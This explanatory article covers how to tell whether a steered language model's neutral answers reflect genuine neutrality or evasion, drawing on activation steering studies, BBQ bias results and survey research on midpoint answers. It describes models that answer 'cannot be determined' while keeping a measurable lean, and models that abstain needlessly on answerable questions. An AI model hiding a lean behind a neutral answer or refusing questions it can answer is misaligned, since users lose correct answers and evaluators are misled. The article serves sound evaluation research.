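# How to tell whether a steered language model has become neutral or is avoiding the question

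## Neutral answers, steering and what can lie behind them

Language models often give neutral answers, meaning answers that take no side. A model rating political statements on a five-point scale may choose the midpoint. A model asked which of two people stole a purse may choose "cannot be determined", and a chatbot may hedge or decline. Developers frequently want more neutral answers, because a model that takes a side on thin evidence can repeat stereotypes, flatter the user or invent facts. Several methods for making models less biased or more cautious do raise the share of neutral answers, but it is harder to establish what such a rise means. The model may have lost a lean, it may have become better at recognizing when a question has no answer, or it may just answer less often while keeping the lean.

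In *Beyond Bias Scores*, Li, Song and colleagues (2026) studied a case where these possibilities can be distinguished. They tested Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model from Alibaba, on 2,864 questions about age from BBQ, a multiple-choice test of social stereotypes whose options always include some version of "cannot be determined". This neutral option is correct when the context leaves the answer open, but in some questions the context settles it. They then altered the model's internal activity with a vector meant to reduce stereotyped answers. On the open questions, "cannot be determined" rose from 2.1% to 34.8% of answers, and BBQ's bias score, on which zero means no lean, fell from 0.344 to 0.101.

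The vector looks successful on those numbers, but the results on the settled questions got worse. The model went from never choosing the neutral option there to choosing it 9.4% of the time, and its accuracy dropped from 65.4% to 47.5%. The bias score also fell partly because the model answered fewer questions, since BBQ multiplies the lean by the share of questions answered. If the lean had stayed the same, the drop in answering alone would have lowered the score to about 0.23, which is nearly half of the fall. Whether the lean itself shrank depends on how it is measured. Under BBQ's own rule, which allows for whether a question is flattering or unflattering, the lean among the answered open questions shrank from about 0.35 to 0.15. But the share of answered questions in which the model named the stereotyped group rose from 53% to 61%.

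Li and colleagues describe this setting as a stress test, and it does not represent steering in general. The same recipe on Llama-3.2-3B, a small model from Meta, shifted which side the model took in all six categories they tried, but barely changed how often it answered in five of them. Researchers therefore have to measure whether an intervention works by suppressing answers for each model, because they cannot tell from the description of the method.

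### How activation steering works

A language model splits text into pieces called tokens and represents each token as a list of numbers. The list passes through a stack of layers, each of which adds to its numbers, and the model computes the next token from the final version. The list at a given layer is called an activation, usually written h. In Qwen3-4B, which has 36 layers, h has 2,560 entries. Activation steering changes h while the model runs, without changing the weights, which are the numbers the model learned in training.

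Turner, Thiergart and colleagues described an early and very simple form of steering in *Steering Language Models with Activation Engineering* (2023). They ran a model on the words "Love" and "Hate" separately, subtracted the "Hate" activations from the "Love" activations, and added a multiple of the difference to the model's activations while it continued another text. Given the opening "I hate you because", the steered model continued, "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever."

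Later work mostly averages over many prompts. Given a set P of prompts with some property and an opposed set N, the contrastive direction is

v = (average of h over P) − (average of h over N)

The reason for averaging and subtracting is easiest to see in the account that Jorgensen, Cope and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Activation Steering in Language Models with Mean-Centring*, gave. They treat each activation as the sum of a feature that the prompts in the set share, an offset common to nearly everything the model processes, and noise peculiar to the single prompt. Averaging shrinks the noise. Subtracting a second average cancels the offset. (Their own second average came from ordinary training text, but they suspect that an opposed set does the same job.)

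Subtraction cannot remove other differences between the two sets. Much of the earlier work on refusal compared harmful instructions from one dataset with harmless ones from another, which differ in more than harmfulness. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa, 2026) instead uses pairs that share a template, such as a question about the release date of the film *Casino Royale* with and without the year that identifies the version. Directions from the matched pairs had consistently larger effects.

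A debiasing vector may capture confidence as well as bias if the model's confidence differs between stereotyped and unstereotyped answers. Li and colleagues found signs of this. Their contrastive direction was almost at right angles to one they had computed specifically to change which group the model prefers, with an average cosine of −0.016 between the two.

Researchers apply a direction in one of two ways. Addition shifts every activation by the same amount:

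h' = h + αv

Removal subtracts the part of h that lies along v:

h' = h − α⟨h, v̂⟩v̂

Here v̂ is v rescaled to length one, ⟨h, v̂⟩ is the size of h's component along v̂, and α sets the strength. Suppose activations had only two entries, with h = (3, 2) and v = v̂ = (1, 0). Addition with α = 2 gives (5, 2), and removal with α = 1 gives (0, 2). Addition changes h by the same amount whatever h contains, and reversing the sign of v reverses the change. The change made by removal is proportional to h's component along v̂, and the sign of v makes no difference.

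The effect of removal depends on α. In the standard form, which *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller* (2025) presents alongside addition, α is 1 and the component disappears. In the age experiment, α was 8, which multiplies the component by 1 − 8 = −7, so (3, 2) becomes (−21, 2). The operation is still called removal, but at this strength it reverses the component and makes it seven times as large.

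Steering a model toward one goal also tends to change its other behavior. In *SteeringSafety*, Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025) steered three models toward one goal at a time and measured the side effects. Steering against hallucination shifted the models' political answers, from 25% toward the right in one model to 28% toward the left in another.

Prompts and further training can produce the same rise in neutral answers as steering. *From Weights to Activations* (Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2026) treats fine-tuning, prompting and steering as alternative ways to adapt a model. Fine-tuning changes the weights, prompting changes the input, and steering changes the activations. When Li and colleagues used an instruction to abstain instead of the steering vector, the share of "cannot be determined" answers to the same open age questions rose from 2.1% to 23.4%, and from 0.4% to 25.1%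 in another model, Mistral-7B.

Fine-tuning can also make a model answer neutrally more often. *Bias Similarity Measurement* (Jeong, Ma and Houmansadr, 2024) compared base models with their instruction-tuned versions, which are further trained to follow requests. For Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 12B, two of Google's open models, the tuned version answered "unknown" on more than half of the open questions where the base model had named a group. Judging a new system prompt or round of training therefore involves much the same problem as judging a steering vector.

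### Refusal, abstention and hedging

The literature uses these words loosely. *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the field, defines abstention as any refusal to answer and treats it as a matter of degree. Partial abstention includes replies such as "I can't answer the question, but I suppose the answer might be..." The survey lists five kinds of wording that signal abstention: the model says that it cannot assist, disputes the question, lays out several perspectives without choosing, answers cautiously with a disclaimer, or says that it doesn't know. It also gives three reasons for abstaining: the question may be ambiguous or incomplete, the model may not know the answer, or answering may conflict with human values such as safety and privacy.

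*From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) uses a narrower sense of abstention, in which a model abstains when it cannot reliably resolve the query. This sense is more useful for evaluating an intervention because declining out of uncertainty and declining on grounds of policy require different evidence. Abstention means declining because the answer is unknown or uncertain, and it can be shown to be mistaken if the model is able to answer the question. Refusal means declining on grounds of policy, and judging it requires a view about the policy. Hedging means giving an answer so qualified, or so evenly spread over several positions, that it commits to very little.

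The grounds for abstaining seem to be less separate than this inside the model. Itai and colleagues computed one direction for ambiguous questions, one for questions about invented entities, and one for harmful requests, using 64 pairs each. Adding a direction in the middle layers of Qwen3-4B could raise abstention, and a direction from one ground also affected abstention on the others. For all three grounds, it also raised abstention on questions the model should have answered. Their models are small, but the result is a reason to expect that steering toward one kind of neutral answer will also produce other kinds.

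### What can produce the same neutral answer

At least seven different states can produce the answer "cannot be determined". A model is genuinely neutral if it has no lean on the question or the evidence does not settle it. A model is evading if it gives a neutral answer even though it can answer correctly or still has a measurable lean.

| State | What is going on | How it counts |
|---|---|---|
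| Balanced preference | Pulls toward each side exist and cancel out | Genuine neutrality |
| No preference | Nothing in the model favours either side | Genuine neutrality |
| Insufficient evidence | Neither the context nor the model's knowledge settles the question | Genuine neutrality |
| Conflicting considerations | Good reasons point both ways | Genuine if they leave the model without a lean, otherwise evasion |
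| A lean left unstated | The model favours a side, and some other measurement detects it | Evasion |
| A trained default phrase | Training has attached a stock reply to a topic or wording | Evasion wherever the model has a lean or can answer correctly |
| Noise from a damaged model | The intervention has degraded the model, and the neutral option happens to win | Neither |

A single score can easily fail to distinguish between several rows of the table. *Investigating Social Bias Changes in Quantized Language Models* (2026) points out that BBQ's score for open questions treats a model as unbiased if it always answers "unknown", and also if it never does but splits its answers evenly between the two groups. The even split is direct evidence of balance, whereas always answering "unknown" is compatible with every row.

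The trained default is probably common. *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025) attributes the largest part of needless abstention to instruction tuning. In its experiments, the tuned models were more accurate than the base models but also abstained more on questions with a known answer, so ignorance is a poor explanation. Abstention was more frequent on unanswerable questions, but it still reached 34.5% on answerable ones.

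Damage is easy to overlook because a broken model that picks "unknown" can look the same in the results as a careful one. When Li and colleagues applied the vector at α = 8, Qwen2.5-7B's perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text, rose from 11.6 to 57.4. Its score on 400 questions from MMLU, a general knowledge test with four options per question, fell from 0.545 to 0.318, not far above the 0.25 expected from guessing. Some of the 34.8% in the age experiment may well belong in the last row of the table.

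Steering can produce a neutral answer in more than one way. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) distinguishes two effects of steering. Steering can move confidence between the concrete answers and the option to abstain, or it can change the rule by which confidence leads to abstention. Neither effect has to change which concrete answer the model favours.

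### Whether the preference changed, and whether the answer was appropriate

Evaluations often conflate whether a model's answer is appropriate with whether the model still leans toward a stereotype. A juror who privately thinks the defendant is guilty may still be right to acquit because the evidence falls short. Similarly, a model may lean toward a stereotype and still be right to answer "cannot be determined" to a BBQ question whose passage does not settle the answer. That reply is not evasive if the model gives it because evidence is missing, which one can check by supplying the evidence and seeing whether the model then answers. Conversely, a model may have lost a stereotype altogether and still reply "cannot be determined" to a passage that plainly names the culprit.

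Jeong and colleagues similarly distinguish fairness through caution, where the model abstains on open questions, from fairness through representation, where the answers it commits to show no lean. Evidence that a model is cautious is only weak evidence that its committed answers show no lean. *To Compare, or Not to Compare* (2026) reports that offering models a neutral option rarely moved their measured preference by more than five percentage points, and concludes that the abstention rate is an unreliable guide to whether a model is unbiased.

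The two questions also need different evidence. Finding out whether a preference changed requires comparing the model's choices before and after steering, either on the questions it still answers or in a setting where it has to choose. To judge whether a neutral answer was appropriate, one needs to know the right answer, which BBQ supplies. There is no answer key for a question such as whether abortion should be legal, and measuring the model won't settle the policy question of whether a chatbot should stay neutral on it.

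Survey researchers have long had trouble telling whether people who choose the middle option are neutral or avoiding the question. Some partly explain these answers by satisficing, which means giving an acceptable answer to avoid the effort of finding the accurate one. Describing models' answers as "low-effort" borrows from this research on people. *Marginal Fidelity Does Not Establish User Simulation in Demographic Synthetic Survey Panels* (2026), which studies models that stand in for survey respondents, mentions satisficing as a possible parallel but states that its experiments identify no psychological mechanism. The tests for models do not need such a mechanism, because they compare outputs or activations under different conditions without assuming that a model feels effort or intends to evade anything.

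Research on human respondents comes first because it offers a model for several of the tests. The tests then follow in order of how much work they require. The first examines the full distribution of answers, because an average near the midpoint can hide a split between two opposing positions. The second separates how often the model answers from what it prefers when it does, which needs only a recount of the same data. The third uses questions to which a neutral answer is wrong, so it requires an answer key. The fourth runs the model again with the neutral option removed or reworded, or with a request for the reason behind a neutral answer. The last and most demanding test checks for a remaining preference in the model's activations and in its behaviour on other tasks.

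## What survey research learned about people who choose the middle option

Survey questions about attitudes often include a middle option, as in "agree, neither agree nor disagree, disagree". Researchers have experimented with this option since the 1940s and still disagree about when to offer it. Leaving it out forces people who have no preference to pick a side. But when it is offered, some people who lean one way may choose it because that is easier than working out what they think, and people with no opinion may choose it to avoid admitting that they have none. Researchers have had to find indirect ways to estimate how many people choose the middle for each reason.

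### The theory of satisficing

The psychologist Jon Krosnick set out the theory of satisficing in *Response strategies for coping with the cognitive demands of attitude measures* (1991). To answer an attitude question carefully, a person has to understand it, search memory for relevant facts and feelings, combine them into a judgment, and match the judgment to one of the options. Krosnick proposed that when this takes a lot of effort, some people search and combine carelessly, or skip both steps. Someone who skips both can answer "neither agree nor disagree" or "don't know", since both look reasonable and require no thought.

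Satisficing should be more likely when the task is difficult, when the respondent has little ability for that kind of thinking, and when the respondent has little motivation. A question about tax rules is difficult for most people. Researchers often use education as a rough measure of ability. Motivation may be low because the topic is dull or the interview has gone on too long. If people choose a neutral answer to save effort, that answer should be more common on hard questions, among less educated people and late in the questionnaire, and less common among people who care about the topic.

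According to this theory, a person who chooses the midpoint has an opinion, or could form one, and the neutral answer hides it. Of the explanations for human midpoint answers, this one most resembles evasion in a model.

### Why split ballots could not settle the matter

The oldest test is the split ballot, in which a random half of the sample is offered a middle option and the other half is not. Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser asked Americans whether marijuana laws should become stricter, become less strict or stay the same, and offered the last option to only some of them. Sturgis, Roberts and Smith (2012) reviewed these experiments in *Middle alternatives revisited*. More people choose the middle when interviewers offer it, but Schuman and Presser found that offering it barely changed the balance between the two sides. Two other teams found changes, but in inconsistent directions.

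A made-up example shows why such results are hard to interpret. Suppose half the sample is offered no middle option, and 60% support a policy while 40% oppose it. The other half is offered one, and 42% support the policy, 28% oppose it and 30% choose the middle. Perhaps the 30% all have a lean, with 18% in favor and 12% against, and chose the middle because it was easier. Or perhaps they have no lean, and similar people in the first half had to pick a side and happened to split 18 to 12. A mixture is also possible. The experiment can't distinguish these cases because it gives only the totals for each half, which are the same in all of them.

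The balance between the two sides can help show whether people who choose the middle option have a lean, if those without one guess at random. In the example, random guessing would add 15 points to each side, so the half who weren't offered a middle option would split 57 to 43 instead of 60 to 40. Forcing people to choose therefore moves the result toward an even split if they guess, and doesn't change it if they lean in the same proportions as everyone else. This works only when the two sides are unequal to begin with. It also fails if people without an opinion base their answers on something the question brings to mind, because those answers could favor either side.

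### The dispute over "no opinion" options

"No opinion" and "don't know" options also let respondents avoid taking a side, and researchers have argued about the same problem with them. Krosnick, Holbrook and colleagues (2002), in *The Impact of "No Opinion" Response Options on Data Quality*, analyzed nine experiments from three household surveys. The people most drawn to "no opinion" had the least education or put little effort into the interview. People also chose it more often on later questions and when they answered secretly instead of aloud.

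Satisficing predicts most of these results, but some have other explanations. Less educated people may choose "no opinion" more often because they have fewer opinions about public policy, and people may find it easier to admit they have no opinion when the interviewer can't hear them.

Krosnick and colleagues also found that leaving out "no opinion" did not lower the quality of the answers. The answers were no less consistent when researchers asked again later, and no less responsive when researchers changed something in the question that ought to matter. Consistency and responsiveness should both have fallen if leaving the option out forced people to invent views. Krosnick and colleagues concluded that offering the option may discourage some people from reporting opinions they really have, and many survey organizations now leave it out.

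Elkjær and Wlezien reassessed this advice in *Estimating public opinion from surveys* (*Political Science Research and Methods*, 2024). They asked 4,810 Americans from an online panel whether they supported or opposed a policy on each of eight issues, and offered "don't know" to a random half. Everyone could skip questions. People without the "don't know" option skipped 10 of 19,240 questions, while people with it skipped or answered "don't know" to 2,868 of 19,240, or 15%. The share who answered "don't know" ranged from about 6% on the minimum wage to 38.5% on the estate tax. The survey later repeated the estate tax question, this time offering "don't know" to the other half, and one respondent complained that the second answer was "forced and therefore invalid".

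Among people who took a side, those who had been offered a "don't know" option were more confident in their answers than those who hadn't, by 0.2 standard deviations on average and 0.6 on the estate tax. Elkjær and Wlezien take this as evidence that the option removes answers from people without real opinions. The evidence is fairly weak, because people with shaky opinions may also be the most tempted to choose "don't know" to save effort.

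The balance of opinion is a better test. Among all respondents, offering "don't know" moved the balance away from an even split by only about one percentage point on average, which could be chance (p = 0.12). On some issues, the effect was much larger among the 18% who knew least about politics. This group divided almost evenly on whether to keep the estate tax when "don't know" wasn't offered, but when it was, only 39% of those who took a side wanted to keep the tax. The best-informed respondents barely changed. On three of the eight issues, the least informed did not move in the predicted direction.

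Elkjær and Wlezien used these shifts to estimate how many people guess. They assumed that people who would have said "don't know" either guess at random or have real preferences, divided in the same way as everyone else's. Let p₁ be support among people who take a side when "don't know" is available, p₀ support when it is not, and d the share who choose "don't know". The share r of would-be "don't knows" who guess is then

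r = (p₁ − p₀) / (d × (p₁ − 0.5))

In the made-up example, a fall from 60% to 57% gives 0.03 / (0.30 × 0.10) = 1, which means everyone is guessing, while no fall gives zero. The averages from the real experiment give roughly 0.01 / (0.15 × 0.18) = 0.37. Elkjær and Wlezien also put the share who are guessing at 37%, with 73% among the least informed and 4% among the best informed. The overall figure is very uncertain because it depends on a one-point shift that may be chance. The difference between the groups is more useful, as it suggests that a "don't know" option mostly removes guesses from people who know little about an issue and real opinions from people who know a lot.

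### Asking people in the middle which way they lean

A more direct approach is to ask people who chose the middle option a second question. Malhotra, Krosnick and Thomas (2009), in *Optimal Design of Branching Questions to Measure Bipolar Constructs*, did this with data from four American surveys. One question was whether respondents approved of President George W. Bush's performance, disapproved, or neither approved nor disapproved. Those who chose "neither" then had to say whether they leaned toward approving, toward disapproving, or did not lean.

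Malhotra and colleagues tested the criterion validity of these reported leans, meaning whether they improved predictions of people's other answers. For instance, someone who leans toward more military spending should name a higher figure when asked how many billions of dollars the government should have spent. If many people who chose the middle option had real leans, moving them to the side they named should improve the predictions.

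Separating out the leaners did not improve the predictions. With every measure scaled from 0 to 1, it changed the strength of the prediction by −0.008 in an internet survey, which could be chance, and by −0.024 in a telephone survey, which was a significant loss. Asking people at the two ends how strongly they felt did improve the predictions, so the method could detect improvements. The result was the same for vaguer middle options, such as keeping spending "about the same". Malhotra and colleagues concluded that "respondents who placed themselves at the midpoint belonged there".

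One important exception is party identification, where the middle category does conceal a lean. Americans who call themselves independents but say they are closer to one party vote almost exactly like that party's weaker supporters. Malhotra and colleagues, who note this exception, suggest that it arises because party identification involves attitudes toward two parties instead of one object.

Later evidence also qualifies the result somewhat. *Middle Alternatives and Measurement Validity* (Wang and Krosnick, 2020) found that a follow-up asking people which way they leaned brought a marginally significant improvement when the middle option was "neither good nor bad", and that forcing people to pick a side by leaving out the middle option made the data worse for some types of question.

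Sturgis and colleagues raised a different objection. People with no opinion who have to name a lean will answer almost at random, and such answers do not improve predictions. Malhotra's results are therefore good evidence that few people in the middle had a usable lean, but the results cannot distinguish people with a middle opinion from people with none.

### Asking people why they chose the middle

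Sturgis and colleagues designed a study to make that distinction. In April and May 2008, interviewers from the polling company Ipsos MORI spoke face to face with 3,113 people in Britain. They asked each person one of three questions, chosen at random: how satisfied they were with the European Commission, how important it was for Britain to be at the forefront of nanotechnology, or whether the advantages of genetically modified food outweighed the dangers. Each question had five options, with a "neither" in the middle. The printed cards did not list "don't know", but interviewers recorded it when people volunteered it.

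Anyone who chose the middle option then heard a follow-up question with three possible answers: "I don't really have an opinion on this issue", "I have an opinion which is right in the middle on this issue", or neither of these. People who answered "neither" explained their answer in their own words, and coders sorted the explanations into categories.

| Topic | Said they had a middle opinion | No opinion, after coding | Middle opinion, after coding | Unclear |
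|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Commission | 16% | 79% | 18% | 3% |
| Nanotechnology | 13% | 84% | 13% | 3% |
| Genetically modified food | 25% | 69% | 26% | 5% |

On the European Commission question, 312 people chose the middle option. In the follow-up, 204 of them said they had no opinion, 51 said they had a middle opinion and 57 said neither. The coders counted 42 of those 57 as having no opinion, mostly because they said they didn't know or lacked information, and six as having a middle opinion. They could not classify the other nine. In total, 246 people were hidden don't-knows, meaning they chose the midpoint but had no opinion when asked. The follow-up reduced the share of people who appeared to be in the middle from 30% of everyone asked this question to less than 6%.

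The correction also affected a comparison between men and women. Men at first appeared significantly more satisfied with the Commission than women. Once Sturgis and colleagues removed the hidden don't-knows, the difference was smaller and no longer statistically significant, though it lost significance partly because the sample had shrunk from 735 to 479.

Sturgis and colleagues tested whether people chose the middle only because their card had no "don't know" option. In October 2008 they asked a new sample of 2,084 people the questions about the Commission and modified food, and half of the sample saw "don't know" on the card. Adding the option hardly changed how many people chose the middle. The share went from 24.7% to 23.9% on the Commission and from 27.6% to 25.0% on modified food. "Don't know" answers on the Commission rose by seven points, but the increase came from people who would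 otherwise have said they were satisfied or dissatisfied. Adding a "don't know" option is therefore not a reliable way to remove hidden don't-knows from the middle.

#### Low effort or embarrassment

Sturgis and colleagues found that hidden don't-knows were more interested in the topic than people who said "don't know" openly, the opposite of what we would expect if people chose the middle to save effort. On the Commission, 46% of the hidden don't-knows said they were fairly or very interested in politics, compared with 30% of those who volunteered "don't know". On modified food, the corresponding figures for interest in science were 36% and 24%. The difference on nanotechnology was in the same direction but not quite significant.

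Sturgis and colleagues think the reason is embarrassment. People who consider themselves interested in public affairs feel that they ought to have an opinion, and "neither agree nor disagree" lets them avoid admitting that they don't. The answer is also literally true for someone with no opinion. This explanation fits the data, but the study measured only interest, not embarrassment. The results are stronger evidence against low effort as the main explanation than they are for embarrassment.

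The follow-up offered no answer for people who leaned one way, so they would have had to choose "neither of the above" and explain. Three people who did so said that the Commission does not have Britain's interests at heart. The coders counted them as having a middle opinion, although the remark sounds negative. "I don't really have an opinion" was also the first answer on the list and easy to give, so some people may still have been satisficing when they chose it. Sturgis and colleagues had no outside criterion, such as later behavior, to check the explanations against.

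The biggest limit is the choice of topics. Sturgis and colleagues picked three issues that few people had thought about so that they could find enough people without opinions, and they expect hidden don't-knows to be less common on familiar issues. Malhotra and colleagues, by contrast, asked about matters such as a sitting president and military spending. The percentages in the table show that most midpoint answers to a question can come from people with no opinion, but they don't estimate how common this is across survey questions in general.

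### What people take the midpoint to mean

Respondents do not agree on what the midpoint means. When Nadler and colleagues asked people how they interpreted it, the most common answers were "no opinion", "don't care", "unsure", "neutral", "equal/both" and "neither". They also gave people different versions of the scale, including one with "neither" in the middle and one with four points followed by a separate "no opinion" option. People chose "neither" more often than "no opinion" on every item, so the wording of a neutral option affects how often people choose it.

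Kankaraš and Capecchi, in *Neither agree nor disagree*, mention that people also choose the middle option because they want to avoid an intrusive question, face a real dilemma, or object to the terms of the question. Kulas, Stachowski and Haynes, in *Middle response functioning in Likert-responses to personality items*, found that people answering personality questionnaires use the middle option to mean "not applicable", even when the instructions imply that they should skip items that don't apply.

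Kulas and Stachowski, in *Middle category endorsement in odd-numbered Likert response scales*, found that people were relatively slow to choose the midpoint, whereas one might expect quick answers if they were mainly saving effort. People also chose it more often on unclear items and tended to use it to mean "it depends". A slow midpoint answer could come from someone weighing a hard question, or from someone who has given up after trying to understand it.

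The same ambiguity affects the human judgments that developers use to train AI systems. Mushkani (2026), in *Pluralistic-Alignment Urbanism*, describes a workshop in Montréal where residents compared pairs of AI-generated pictures of public spaces. One picture in each pair came from a model trained partly on earlier human preferences. Residents chose "neutral" in 1,100 of 2,100 comparisons. They preferred the trained model's picture in 70% of the remaining comparisons, but only a third of the total.

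Mushkani proposes a statistical model to separate the possible reasons for these neutral choices. If P is the probability that a person answers "neutral", the model is roughly

log(P / (1 − P)) = baseline + criterion + source of the prompt + β × similarity of the pictures + response time + person + prompt

The criterion is the quality that the person is judging, such as safety or comfort. A large positive β would mean that people answer "neutral" more often when the pictures look alike, as expected if they see a near tie. Response time is used as a proxy for fatigue. The terms for the person and the prompt account for people who habitually choose "neutral" and for prompts that are hard to judge. If neutral answers remained common after these adjustments, that would suggest that the comparison has no clear winner on that criterion. Mushkani reports that "neutral" was more common for similar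 pictures and vague prompts, but gives no estimates from the model, so the model is only a proposed design for now. Given what Kulas and Stachowski found, response time may also be a poor measure of fatigue.

People can choose a neutral option for two very different reasons even when they are not fatigued. *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) separates indifference, where neither option matters more to the person, from conflict, where the person has reasons that pull both ways. A forced choice records both as if they were firm preferences. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) looks for a related problem in how people rate the harmfulness of prompts on a 100-point scale. If someone's ratings of two prompts with the same meaning differ by more than 30 points, the paper classifies the preference as constructed on the spot from the wording. If someone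 rates the more harmful of two prompts as less harmful by more than 15 points, it classifies the rating as a non-attitude, an answer with no real opinion behind it. These labels are interpretations, since someone reading carelessly could produce either pattern. But asking twice and checking for consistency does not depend on people's explanations of their own answers.

### What carries over to language models

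Evaluators of language models can borrow three methods from this research: varying the options, asking a follow-up question, and checking answers against an outside criterion.

Varying the options is easier with a model than with people. People remember a question they have just answered, so survey researchers usually give each version to a different group and can compare only the totals. Evaluators can ask the same model the same question in separate sessions, with and without a neutral option, and see which side it picks when it can no longer answer neutrally. *To Compare, or Not to Compare* and other experiments have done this. The basic difficulty of the split ballot remains, however, because a model that has to choose will name a side even if it favors neither.

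Researchers can ask the model a follow-up question about whether it lacks evidence, has no preference or sees good reasons on both sides. Sturgis and colleagues had to trust people's explanations of their own answers. There is less reason to trust a model's explanation, because the training or steering that produced the neutral answer may also have shaped the explanation. It is still worth collecting, but it needs checking like any other output.

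An outside criterion provides that check. Malhotra and colleagues used spending figures and ratings of politicians, and the votes of independents revealed leanings that their label hid. For a model, the criterion might be an answer key, or the model's choices in a task that never asks for an opinion. Suppose a steered model says it has no view on two political parties but consistently writes more persuasive speeches for one of them. Its neutral answer would then be like that of an independent who always votes for the same party.

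The survey findings apply less well to models than the methods do. Sturgis and colleagues were mainly concerned with hidden don't-knows, because analysts had treated them as middle opinions. These matter less in judging whether a model is evading, since a model with no opinion has no lean to hide. A neutral answer from a model that does lean is more worrying. Malhotra and colleagues found that such answers were uncommon among people on the issues they studied, but that is no reason to expect them to be uncommon in models, whose developers may have trained them to answer neutrally whatever their leans.

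Applying the psychological explanations for people's midpoint answers to language models requires separate evidence. People may choose the midpoint because they tire late in a questionnaire, but fatigue from earlier questions cannot explain the answers of a model that gets each question in a new session. A model's preference for the midpoint also does not show that it is embarrassed by its ignorance, because training that rewarded noncommittal replies could produce the same pattern. Evaluators could test for that effect by comparing the model before and after the training.

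Difficulty and ability have rough counterparts in models, but they help little in detecting evasion. If a model gives more neutral answers to questions it tends to get wrong, those answers may accurately reflect the limits of its knowledge.

Response time is even less informative. It depends on the hardware, how many other requests the system is handling and how much text the model writes. If the model answers with a single letter, choosing the neutral option takes about as much computation as choosing any other. Models that write out their reasoning produce more text for some questions than for others, but a short chain of reasoning before a neutral answer is not in itself a sign of evasion, because the question may plainly lack the information needed to answer it.

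## Reading the whole distribution of answers, not the average

Evaluators often report that steering moved a model's average answer toward the middle of the scale. Before asking why the model gives neutral answers, they need to check that it does, because other answers can also average out to the middle. Suppose 1 is the most left-wing answer on a political scale, 3 is neutral and 5 is the most right-wing. A model will average 3 if it always answers 3, if it chooses all five options equally often, or if it answers 1 half the time and 5 the other half.

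Variance and entropy distinguish these cases. If pₖ is the share of answers at point k and m is the average, then

variance = Σ pₖ (k − m)²

entropy = −Σ pₖ log₂ pₖ

Variance measures how far the answers lie from their average, while entropy measures how evenly they are spread over the options, regardless of where those options are on the scale.

| Answers | Average | Variance | Entropy (bits) | Share at 3 |
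|---|---|---|---|---|
| All at 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| Evenly spread over 1 to 5 | 3 | 2 | 2.32 | 20% |
| Half at 1, half at 5 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0% |
| Half at 3, a quarter each at 1 and 5 | 3 | 2 | 1.5 | 50% |

The last row has the same variance as the even spread, although half of its answers are neutral. Entropy can mislead too, since a model that alternates between 2 and 4 has the same entropy as one that alternates between 1 and 5. With only five options, the easiest approach is to report the share of answers each one received.

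Steering could produce any of these patterns. A vector that makes the neutral option more likely on every question would move all the answers to 3. If steering damages the model so much that its answers no longer depend on the question, they could spread evenly across the options or settle on one, possibly the midpoint. A split between 1 and 5 could appear if steering pushes some answers left and others right, or if it makes the model agree with everything. When half the statements are left-wing and half right-wing, a model that always strongly agrees scores 1 on one half and 5 on the other.

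Asking each question several times gives more information about a split. The variance has two parts:

total variance = average variance within a question + variance between the questions' averages

If the model always answers 1 on half the questions and 5 on the other half, the variance of 4 is all between questions. If it picks 1 or 5 at random every time, the variance is nearly all within questions. Recording only the model's most likely answer hides this difference, so evaluators have to sample several answers to each question or reword it.

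A model can look moderate on average because its strong positions cancel out. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) compared 43 models with American voters, legislators and Supreme Court justices by giving the models the same survey questions, bills and cases. The models looked moderate overall, but a single model could be to the left of committed Democrats on one topic and to the right of committed Republicans on another. The models' answers mostly stayed the same when the researchers shuffled the options, so random choice is a poor explanation for these positions.

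Aldahoul and colleagues point out that human voters can also look moderate because they have no opinions, mostly moderate opinions, or strong opinions that offset each other. Political scientists disagree about which of these is most common.

### Central scores on a test with no midpoint

The Political Compass Test places people on an economic axis from left to right and a social axis from libertarian to authoritarian, based on how much they agree with 62 propositions. Both axes run from −10 to 10. The four possible answers range from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree" with no neutral option, so a score near (0, 0) has to come from answers on opposite sides that cancel out.

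Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the digital spectrum*, gave this test to eight models from Google's Gemma 3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3 families, in 14 languages. They sampled 300 configurations for each model, varying the language, the wording of the instructions, and the labels and order of the options, among other details. They also submitted 372 random sets of answers to the test's website and worked out from the results how it computes scores.

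Random answers give an expected score of (0, 0), because every scored proposition has two options on each side of its axis. A model that chooses by position, always picking the first option, would score about (0, 4.36) in the usual order, where "strongly disagree" comes first, and would look clearly authoritarian. To correct for this, Debevc and colleagues also presented the options in reverse, where the same habit means strongly agreeing with everything. Averaging over the different orders removes the false authoritarian score, but the model then also scores (0, 0) and looks politically centrist.

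For this reason, Debevc and colleagues warn that scores near the origin "do not prove centrism". They added two measures based on the model's most likely answer to each proposition. Extremeness is the share of propositions on which that answer is one of the two "strongly" options. Directional agreement is the share on which that answer favors a chosen political direction. When the researchers told a model to play a political role, they chose that role's direction. Otherwise they chose the libertarian left, where earlier studies had placed most models. A model that ignores what the propositions mean should score 0.50 on directional agreement.

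| Model and instruction | Extremeness (economic / social) | Directional agreement (economic / social) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B, no role | 0.79 / 0.78 | 0.50 / 0.50 |
| Gemma 3 1B, centrist | 0.76 / 0.76 | 0.50 / 0.50 |
| Gemma 3 27B, no role | 0.61 / 0.57 | 0.71 / 0.70 |
| Gemma 3 27B, centrist | 0.21 / 0.26 | 0.64 / 0.71 |
| Qwen 3 32B, no role | 0.67 / 0.66 | 0.67 / 0.69 |
| Qwen 3 32B, centrist | 0.41 / 0.47 | 0.64 / 0.67 |

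Gemma 3 1B, the smallest model, landed near the origin even though most of its answers were strong. It was probably not responding to the content of the propositions. Firm views that happen to divide evenly between the two sides could also produce its directional agreement of 0.50, but the figure stayed at 0.50 whichever role the researchers assigned. Gemma 3 27B reached 0.84 on the economic axis and 0.94 on the social axis when told to answer as a libertarian leftist.

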